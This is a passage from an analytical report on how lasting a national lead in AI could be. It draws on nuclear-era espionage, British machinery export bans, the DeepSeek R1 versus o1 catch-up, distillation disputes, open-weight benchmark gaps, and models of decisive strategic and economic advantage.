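| China | 1964 (19) | 1967 (15) | 1971 (12) |

The median lag in each column is ten to eleven years, but the Soviet Union, the closest rival, was much faster, and its lag fell from four years to one. A few entries make one side or the other look better than it was. The Soviet test of 1953 got most of its power from fission, and a true fusion bomb followed in 1955. The missile dates fit deployment better than invention, because the Soviet Union flew an ICBM in August 1957, before the United States had one that worked. Britain bought its missile, Polaris, from the United States.

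States could change places between one bomb and the next. China was four years behind France with the fission bomb but a year ahead with the fusion bomb. Each lag also depended partly on when a government decided to try and how much it was willing to spend. In the ten-state race, all ten are already trying and the slowest starts only a year behind, so lags of fifteen years are a bad guide. The Soviet row is the closest match, because the Soviet Union was a determined rival with capable scientists and a stolen design.

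### Why a stolen design was not enough

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge, and that if everyone who had it died without training successors, the bomb would partly have to be reinvented. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, they point out that Soviet designers tried simply to copy the first American plutonium bomb and took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it wanted but still had to learn to use it. Designers at Los Alamos had a million lines of simulation software, yet insisted they still needed human judgment, and the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers left.

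The Soviet delay is weak evidence for this, because a shortage of uranium would have caused a delay whatever the designers knew. Britain's case is also hard to interpret, because several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb and brought their experience home, yet Britain still took longer than the Manhattan Project had. Those scientists may have lacked the necessary skills, since a theorist can't necessarily machine plutonium. Britain may also have been short of money and plants.

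An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s suggests that design was the easier part of making a bomb. According to *Nautilus' How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory hired young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one using only unclassified information, and they produced a credible design. But they didn't have to make the plutonium or build the device, and they already knew that a bomb was possible. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that a state willing to take shortcuts could build a crude bomb fairly quickly.

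Copying seems to have become harder as weapons have become more complicated. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) compares China with Germany before the First World War, when both were rising powers. Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*. A century later, China struggled to match American stealth fighters, even though it had foreign investment, trade and large-scale cyberespionage to help it, which Germany had lacked. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, they explain that impurities in a turbine blade, or slight errors in the tolerances of its cooling holes, can destroy an engine. Stolen drawings may be out of date or may leave out how the factory makes a material. China had worked on this type of jet engine since the 1980s and spent over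 $20 billion in a decade, but its best engines were still exploding in ground tests.

Seven years later, 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (2026) reports that China's J-20 fighter is entering service with a Chinese engine that is more powerful on paper than the American F-22's, although nobody outside China knows how reliable it is. The F-22 entered service in 2005, so by this measure China lagged by about two decades. ASPI's *Rising dragon, slumbering Sam* (2025) cites an estimate that China builds 120 J-20s a year. The Gillis said that some countries might catch up with time and effort, and China has done roughly that.

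The argument depends heavily on the choice of weapon. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that precision-guided weapons are a closer parallel to the *Dreadnought* than stealth fighters are, and that China mastered those more successfully. A follower can also spend money on countering the invention. A US Air Force study described in Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) found that China had invested heavily in layered air defenses as well as its own stealth aircraft. It also argued that Chinese analysts gave too much credit to the technology and too little to the tactics around it.

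A model's weights are a file, so they are much easier to copy than a jet engine. The method for training the next model is harder to copy, as the engine is, because it combines data, software and thousands of chips, and small errors can ruin months of work. But a failed training run wastes less time than a failed engine program, and the thief can read the stolen code line by line to find its own mistakes. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies to A's method, but the delay would probably be months instead of decades.

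### Britain's bans on exporting machines and people

If know-how travels with people, a leading state might try to keep those people at home. Britain did this for about a century. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy 1977) lists the laws, beginning with a 1695 statute on textile machinery. A 1718 act restricted foreigners from recruiting skilled workers, and later acts covered more tools and trades, eventually including coal miners. Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824 and lifted the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

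Foreign governments and manufacturers got around the bans almost from the start. *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between Britain and France, describes how the French kept recruiting British workers and acquiring British machines throughout the eighteenth century. Jeremy studied the Board of Trade's records and concluded that officials were very ingenious in enforcing the laws, but that the laws became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time.

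By the 1840s smuggling machinery out of Britain was an ordinary business with known prices. A machine-makers' pamphlet quoted in *Exportation of Machinery*, in Hansard's record of British parliamentary debates, put the average premium at 25% for all the machinery of a cotton mill and 40 to 50% for bulky machines. One exporter shipped five hundred blades for a cloth-cutting machine by declaring them as blades for cutting chaff, and boasted about it.

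William Gladstone, Britain's trade minister, told Parliament in August 1843 that the ban on exporting machinery was "nugatory", according to Hansard. Smugglers shipped machines in pieces. If customs officers seized a piece, it was worthless to anyone else, so the owner could buy it back for almost nothing and export it again. The law also listed old machines but not new ones. The ban had encouraged Belgium to build its own machinery industry, whose exports rose from £69,000 in 1834 to £236,000 in 1838. Britain had helped by allowing free export of many machine tools, which foreigners could use to make the banned machines themselves.

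Gladstone and the machine-makers wanted the ban gone, so their figures may be biased. Gladstone conceded that experience had seemed to support the monopoly for a time. Buyers who depended on smuggling had once paid 50% more for their machines than British manufacturers did. That was a small handicap in textiles, because by one estimate machinery made up only about 5% of the value of the finished goods. The same premium on AI chips would hurt a follower far more, since compute is one of the largest costs of frontier AI.

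Having the machines often wasn't enough either. Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution* describes strong foreign demand for experienced British engineers, because buyers of machines and designs often made no progress without them. In the United States, Alexander Hamilton and the economist Tench Coxe inspired a Society for Establishing Useful Manufactures, which tried to bring British factory methods to New Jersey. Garmon says it failed because its founders couldn't adapt those methods to a country of farmers. Britain kept an industrial lead for decades while its secrets were leaking, and the export bans probably explain little of that lead.

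### Whether AI secrets would leak as fast

Ord argues from the atomic case that even an AI group with security as tight as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas to rivals roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Those rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time to make its AI safe. He concludes that safety research can't wait until general AI is nearly finished.

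The range matches most of the intervals in the table of Soviet thefts. Plutonium falls outside it only if we count from the theory in 1940. But the table includes only ideas that leaked, and only to the country that spied on the project most successfully. Germany never found out about its mistake with graphite, and neither Germany nor Japan appears to have learned much by spying. The figures are therefore a reasonable guide to how fast a determined, well-placed thief can work, but not to how likely a given follower is to succeed.

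Soviet spies had advantages that future spies might not have. Many educated people in the West sympathized with communism, and by one estimate Cambridge University alone had about 150 members of communist cells. The Soviet Union was also a wartime ally and openly received American equipment and industrial information. Its recruiters rarely offered physicists money and had more success appealing to the good of the world. Ord suggests that a belief in open technology could play a similar role in AI. So could the belief that no single country should control a technology this powerful, which some of A's researchers might sincerely hold.

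Stealing the atomic bomb's secrets took very few people. Los Alamos had several thousand staff and four known spies, or about one in a thousand, well below the 1% a year assumed earlier for a secret shared among researchers. Los Alamos was also an isolated army site in wartime, whereas staff at an AI company go home at night, change employers, and work on computers connected to the outside world. At 3,000 characters a page, the 10,000 pages that Soviet couriers carried over several years would come to 30 megabytes, which even a connection limited to one megabit a second could send in four minutes.

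An AI company has some defenses that Groves lacked. It can record who opens a file and let researchers use a tool without seeing how it works. Both would have made spying harder for Fuchs, but like the stricter security levels, they have to be in place before the discovery. For a top-priority target, stealing the idea itself seems likely to take two months to two years, and two months is more plausible if the idea fits on a page.

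How much this helps a follower depends on how long the follower takes to put the idea to work. Suppose B, which was level with A, steals the method after two months and can use it at once. B is then a month and a half behind, measured at A's new speed. If B needs another year to get the method working, it ends up ten and a half months behind. With a delay of four years, like the Soviet one, the gap would be more than three years.

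| Time until the method leaks | B can use it at once | B needs another year | B needs another four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 months behind | 10.5 months behind | 37.5 months behind |
| 2 years | 18 months behind | 27 months behind | 54 months behind |

If A's speed-up stays at four, a follower that already has chips and experienced engineers and steals the method after two years does better than one that steals it after two months but then has to build an industry. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build reactors after it had the design. A state close to AGI would already have data centers and trained staff, so the delay between stealing the method and using it should be much shorter than the Soviet Union's four years, unless the method needs far more compute than the state owns.

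## How quickly AI advances spread between countries today

DeepSeek took 130 days to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. That falls within Ord's range of two months to two years, though no one has shown that DeepSeek stole the method. An advance can reach another country through published papers and weights, staff who change jobs, distillation, theft of trade secrets, or independent rediscovery. Several of these can happen at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

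### From o1 to R1

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on September 12, 2024, and revealed the general idea behind it. The company had improved the model's written reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. OpenAI's charts showed that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time for the model to think. The results also showed that the idea was worth copying. On the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

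OpenAI published a few samples of o1's reasoning but otherwise showed users only a summary, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It didn't explain how it rewarded good reasoning, which problems it used, or what it had tried without success. Many outsiders guessed that o1 depended on grading each step separately or on searching through a tree of possible steps.

DeepSeek had to find out which guesses were right. According to its paper on R1, it tried both step-by-step grading and tree search and couldn't make either work well at scale. A simpler method worked. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. If an attempt earns reward r, and the group of attempts has mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, the attempt's weight in training is

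A = (r − μ) / σ

Suppose four of sixteen attempts at a problem are right, and a right answer earns one point. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so training pushes the model toward each right attempt with a weight of 1.73 and away from each wrong one with a weight of 0.58. If all sixteen are right, or all wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The developer therefore needs many problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, with answers that a program can check.

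With this method, DeepSeek raised its base model's score on the AIME from 15.6% to 71%. The result, R1-Zero, mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek then started again, training the base model on a few thousand readable examples before the reinforcement learning. The final R1 scored 79.8%, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. DeepSeek had shown a preview 69 days after OpenAI previewed o1, and it released R1 on January 20, 2025.

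DeepSeek could develop R1 that fast because it already had a strong base model, V3. It later put the cost of R1's reasoning training at $294,000, a small addition to the millions it had spent on V3. A state without a model like V3 would have had to build one first.

The 130 days also start only at the public announcement. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which could solve some mathematics problems. In July 2024, it reported that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. The project seems to have led to o1. If it did, OpenAI had the beginnings of the method about 14 months before DeepSeek released R1.

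American officials suspect that DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to help develop its own. Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface in 2024, according to the journal Just Security. DeepSeek says it did not train R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models, although V3's training data included web pages with text those models had generated. Both accounts could be partly true. Answers from OpenAI's models might have made V3 better, but o1's full reasoning was hidden, so DeepSeek still had to find its own way to train a model to reason.

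### Papers and open weights

DeepSeek published R1's weights along with a paper describing the method. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect for less than $30 in a small model that played a number game, though this was far from reproducing R1 itself. People who had DeepSeek's method could start testing it the same day, whereas rivals who had only OpenAI's announcement needed months.

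DeepSeek also used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples, used them to train smaller models to reason, and published those models too. Some were versions of Llama, from the American company Meta. An American advance had therefore spread to China and back into an American model in a little over four months, without either government arranging it.

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models. Open weights therefore limit how far the followers in the ten-state race can fall behind, but only while developers keep publishing them, and governments could discourage that. China proposed export controls on some AI technologies in October 2026, though the draft exempts technology that is already public.

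### Researchers who change jobs

Companies also acquire tacit knowledge by hiring researchers from their rivals. After 17 years at Google, Wu Yonghui moved to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Yao Shunyu worked on AI agents at OpenAI before joining the Chinese company Tencent, which made Yao its chief AI scientist in December 2025.

It is hard to say how much such hiring has contributed, because the companies that attract these people are usually strong already. DeepSeek seems to have depended on it very little. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had some experience in the United States. China has enough trained people to work out most things at home, but a smaller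 country trying to catch up may not, and would gain more from each person it hired.

### Distillation

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation, describes an early case in which Chinese researchers trained a model on a stronger one's answers. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI's o1 came out, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 of its answers, translating them with another OpenAI model, and assembling 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a team pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it in training many times.

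A distilled model gains only some of the stronger model's skills, and its developer still needs compute to train and run it. The developer also doesn't learn how the stronger model acquired those skills. In the running example, a follower could become better at research by distilling A's published models, but it would not learn A's method from them. If A kept its best models internal, the follower could not distill them.

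The dispute over distillation became one between governments in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

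On September 8 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies, those three plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies listed the American models each company had targeted since late 2024 and described how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They argued that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop.

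China had already answered similar charges. In the spring, its embassy in Washington called a White House memo on distillation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. When American officials raised the issue at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique, AsiaOne reports. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers in many countries use it, often on their own models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing systems, so the legal argument is largely about fraudulent accounts and broken contracts.

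The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped China catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each account suits the people giving it, since the American one supports tighter restrictions and the other gives Chinese engineers more credit.

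Public measurements are inconclusive, but they make the claim that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers have caught up look too strong. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months in the first five months of 2026. If distillation had driven the catch-up since late 2024, this gap should have shrunk. However, it might have grown much more without distillation, since the United States was restricting China's access to chips over the same period. The earlier average is also an imperfect measure of China's lag because it includes years when American companies made many of the best open models. R1's training method is better evidence that Chinese developers can do more than copy answers.

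Distillation also leaves the follower dependent on whoever builds the stronger model. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on it could stifle original work. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

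### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of the company's confidential files to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The files described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to run its AI data centers. During the same period Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another. Ding told potential investors that it was possible to build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

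Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024, nearly two years after the copying began. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage, which is theft meant to benefit a foreign government, and seven counts of stealing trade secrets.

Nobody has publicly identified a Chinese system built from the files. A design for a data center that runs on Google's own chips is of limited use to a startup that can't make or buy them, much as the Soviet Union couldn't use a bomb design without uranium. Still, one employee copied the material for almost a year without elaborate equipment. A fully successful theft might never reach a court, so the Ding case is a poor guide to how often such thefts happen or how much they achieve.

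### Rediscovery without a spy

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Both combine the same products, but the permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts some. This difference makes the determinant easy to compute for large tables. The proofs show that the permanent is hard to compute, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

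Either company could have found the proof without stealing it. Both had models of similar strength, trained on much the same mathematical literature, and specialists all knew of the problem. Each could also verify its own result in Lean, a proof-checking language. When a problem is hard mainly because existing tools are too weak, everyone whose tools become strong enough may solve it at around the same time. In December, the two companies also announced that they had separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

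A company with a finished proof has every reason to publish it as soon as a rival publishes, so a shared release date doesn't mean that both companies made their discoveries on the same day. Both companies are also based in San Francisco, where staff at one laboratory may hear that another is close to a result. Even from a rumor, a rival would learn which problem deserved more compute.

On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot AI presented Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that it also compared with o1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot had found that it could do without tree search and step-by-step grading. Both companies were in China and could draw on OpenAI's announcement, but neither had the other's paper. This case is closer to A's situation than a famous mathematical problem is, because the followers knew only roughly what they were looking for.

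A's method would probably be harder to rediscover than a proof. A's rivals wouldn't know exactly what to look for, and they would have to test each candidate with expensive experiments instead of a proof checker. If A used its best model to find the method, B could try the same search immediately, because it had an equally strong model at the time. J would need a year just to build one. Secrecy is therefore a weak defense against B even if A's security is perfect, but it could hold J off for longer.

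### How the measured gaps are calculated

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). This lag is the number of days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score on an index that combines several tests. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days before December 3, and the newer Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368.

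Part of this gap comes from when it was measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until another open model beats Kimi's score. The gap also isn't simply between America and China, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American developer who wanted the strongest downloadable model would have chosen a Chinese one.

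Epoch AI arrived at its average of four months by counting an open model as having caught up unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model to have the higher score, the average rose to six months on the same data.

In October, the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, according to Barry's analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, which was released in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which was released in April and scored 162. By October, the leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests, and Kimi K3.1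 Pro had not yet been released.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured a somewhat smaller gap in the summer. Its study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared an earlier version, GLM-5.2, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

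| Measurement | Ability | Gap | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days | Time since a public closed model first reached the same score |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule | Time since the best closed model was no better, allowing for statistical error |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Time since closed models had similar scores |
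| AISI, summer 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on a long attack | Time between releases of models that performed alike |

Open models may also do better on well-known tests than in real use. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to. The private tests are probably the better guide for a state that needs the model to do research.

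### Models that rivals cannot see

All these measurements are based on models that outsiders can test. A laboratory normally has a new model for some time before the public does, and it may never release its best one. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low partly for this reason. Even a small delay affects these measurements. Google gave selected partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, but did not release it to the public until October 13.

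The delay was much longer for OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1. OpenAI presented o3 on December 20, 2024, a month before R1 came out, and released it nearly four months later, in April 2025. When commentators were discussing how closely DeepSeek had caught up with o1, OpenAI already had a better model that comparisons of public models could not yet include.

The benchmark gap measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, while a lead, in the sense used for the ten states, is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. The two are equal only if the follower moves as fast as the leader did. If the leader has recently sped up, the follower may need much longer than three months to cover the leader's last three months of work.

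If A published nothing after its discovery, public benchmarks could greatly understate its lead. Suppose A's last public model is as good as its best private one on the day of the discovery. J, working at the old pace, matches that public model 12 months later, so the benchmark gap between them falls from a year to zero. Over the same 12 months, A's real lead over J grows from 12 months to 48, measured at the old pace.

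## When a lead lasts and when it disappears

A's lead over J can grow from 12 months to 48 in a year only if A keeps advancing four times as fast as J and J never gets the method. How long a leader can stay faster than its rivals depends on why it is faster. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) bases the leader's advantage on secret ideas, while Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) bases it on the size of a country's economy. Sytsma's RAND study, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), models a loop in which better AI leads to wider use, which in turn improves the AI.

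### A hoard of ideas

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that even if AI progress is gradual, one project could pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use all the published ideas plus the ones it has discovered and kept secret, so the project with the most secret ideas has the most ideas in total. He was answering a common argument that one project is very unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage if progress is gradual, because it would have to out-invent everyone else put together.

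Suppose each of the ten states makes ten useful discoveries a month. The nine followers publish theirs and A publishes nothing. A can then use 100 new ideas a month and each follower can use 90. After a year A is 120 ideas ahead of every follower, although the followers together have discovered nine times as many as A. If having more ideas speeds up research, A's lead grows even faster.

The assumptions in this example favor A. The followers could stop publishing, or share ideas only among themselves. They could also rediscover A's ideas, as happened when two companies proved VP ≠ VNP at about the same time.

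Kokotajlo expected secrets to leak only a little faster than today even if research ran 10 to 100 times as fast, because spying would still depend on people and institutions. If so, faster research favors the leader. If a secret takes two months to leak regardless of the pace of research, a leader working at four times the old pace will have done eight months' worth of work by then. Kokotajlo's historical evidence is weaker. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb, but the shortage of uranium and factories explains much of that delay.

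### Industrial-revolution years

To estimate how large a lead would be enough, Kokotajlo borrowed a forecast from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expected the future to resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo argued that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and a lead of about four months when it is a hundred times as fast.

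| Lead | Industrial-revolution years at 10 times the pace | At 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 | 50 |
| 1 year | 10 | 100 |
| 3 years | 30 | 300 |

Kokotajlo equates six months with 15 to 150 years, but this is three times too high, since a multiplier of 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years. The error matters because the essay's scenario ends with a lead of exactly six months. That lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, so it falls short over more than half of Christiano's range.

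The 30-year mark is a rough guess, and Kokotajlo admitted to not being a historian. It also fits the age of battleships better than the nuclear age, because a country with the technology of 1995 would have had no reliable defense against the missiles of 1965.

### Paying for secrecy

Christiano objected that a project that sells nothing will run short of money. Companies let others use their technology because the payments fund more research, so a company that refuses to sell has less to spend than its competitors. Kokotajlo had pointed to DeepMind, whose parent company was then covering losses of about a billion dollars a year. But patient investors can't keep up for long if the economy is growing very fast and progress depends on buying compute. If world spending on AI doubles every year, a fund that could pay for 8% of it today could pay for only 1% in three years.

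Kokotajlo's better answer was that a government could fund a secret project by taxing the whole economy, including the companies getting rich from published AI, so the project's budget would rise as the economy grows. Christiano disagreed mainly about companies. He agreed that a major power could pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that faster progress would shorten the time this takes.

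The objection is weaker for A because A is a state, but a small state could still run out of money. Its taxes might not cover the compute it needs, and its economy would grow more slowly if its own companies couldn't benefit from the method. A could ease both problems by selling access to its models while hiding how they work, much as Google earns money from search without publishing its algorithms.

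### Distance and time

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. "My original argument was wrong," he wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused how many ideas ahead the leader is with how long a follower needs to catch up. A follower that is D ideas behind and gains v ideas a month needs D/v months to reach the leader's present position.

In the example, a follower that gains 90 ideas a month needs 40 days to make up A's 120 secret ideas. If new methods then make research ten times as fast everywhere, the follower gains 900 ideas a month and needs only four days. To stay 40 days ahead, A would need 1,200 secret ideas.

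Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with projects if they all keep all their ideas secret. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from published research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows slightly, while the time between them shrinks a lot.

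The mistake also undermines the conversion into industrial-revolution years. Unless the leader adds to its hoard, a three-year lead shrinks to less than four months after a tenfold acceleration. That shorter lead is still worth three industrial-revolution years, not 30.

In winning a war, how much better the leader's technology is may matter more than how many months ahead the leader is. The leader's weapons are just as effective even if a rival could build the same ones next month, though the leader has less time to use them. When a reader suggested that a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas, Kokotajlo replied "Maybe" and said one could probably build a better model on that basis.

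Unlike the wind, A's discovery at first speeds up only A. A's lead therefore grows in both distance and time until a follower gets the method.

In his review, Kokotajlo thought that a single company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. If the ten states did equal amounts of research and A's research then became four times as fast, A's share of the total would rise from 10% to 31%.

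### Growing faster by being larger

In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson asks whether a leader could come to dominate simply through economic growth, without threatening anyone. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can use its output to build more workers, who produce more output. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones. For a country whose output starts at Y0, Forethought uses the equation

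Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where t is time and k is the strength of the effect. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. In the next table, world output starts at 100 and k is 0.001 per year. A has 60% of the total and grows at 6% a year, while everyone else together has 40% and grows at 4%.

| Year | A's output | Everyone else's output | A's share |
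|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Here A's share passes 90% within 16 years, whereas it would stay at 60% if both economies grew at the same constant rate. Within 17 years the equation gives A infinite output, so it can only describe the period before energy, materials or something else limits growth. Davidson thinks factories and machines could eventually double within weeks, which would put that limit very far off, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

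Trade makes the condition for outgrowing the world stricter. If A has 25% of world output and the others trade freely with one another, they behave like a single economy three times A's size and outgrow A. A therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the others without trading with them. The United States has about a quarter today. Davidson suggests it could reach about 70% if its share rose as Britain's did in the Industrial Revolution, when it grew eightfold. The eightfold increase has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times 25% is more than the whole world's output. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the United States about 73%.

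No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive even for a country with more than half of world output. The United States, for example, would have to reinvent the chip-making machines it now buys from ASML. Davidson imagines a break that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. If the leader's output then doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months, and if it doubled every week, in about 11 days. The leader could also reduce its trade gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate better terms.

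Davidson finds the diffusion objection fairly convincing. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and China caught up so quickly in the twentieth century. In year 15 of the table, A grows at 60% a year and everyone else at 10%. Copying would have to add 50 percentage points to the others' growth just to keep A's share from rising. Catching up has never added nearly that much to a country's growth, but followers have also never had such fast-improving technology to copy.

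Blocking diffusion would mean turning down profitable sales. Davidson gives the example of American AI systems telling German workers how to make better robots in German factories. Both countries would gain, but Germany would have the robots, which could then build the next generation. If several American companies competed for such deals, German firms might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its companies from selling abroad, perhaps losing the business to China. Davidson thinks the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort like this, and doesn't know whether it would.

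Even a successful leader might lose its lead later, because it stops improving as technology approaches its ultimate limits, and the others catch up. Davidson suggests a country could make a temporary lead permanent by seizing resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

Turning better AI into a larger economy would also take time. Davidson considers a company that starts with $1 trillion of machines and buildings and tries to overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. To do so in nine months, it would have to double its machines and buildings every month. Davidson estimates that just after AGI they would double closer to once a year, and at that rate overtaking the world would take almost nine years. He later thought faster doubling was more plausible if a burst of software progress came first. Without such a burst, a research lead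 of a few months is too short to build a dominant economy, and the followers would have years to copy the leader.

### When better AI and wider use feed each other

Sytsma calls a lead a decisive economic advantage if economic forces keep widening it, so that the follower can't restore the balance with any policy available to it. This is less than world domination, because a much richer country may still be unable to force others to obey.

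The RAND model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. The gap in the quality of their AI is Δx, the gap in how widely their economies use it is Δz, and the gap in hardware is Δh. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so zero means equality and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

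change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh)

change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

The symbols φ, ξ and ψ stand for the leader's head start, which fades after three months to two years. Δy is the income gap. The other symbols describe how strongly each gap affects itself and the others.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in RAND's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the quality gap on itself: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it | −0.30 to 0.50 |
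| λz | How quickly the gap in use closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How quickly the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves AI, through data and experience | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
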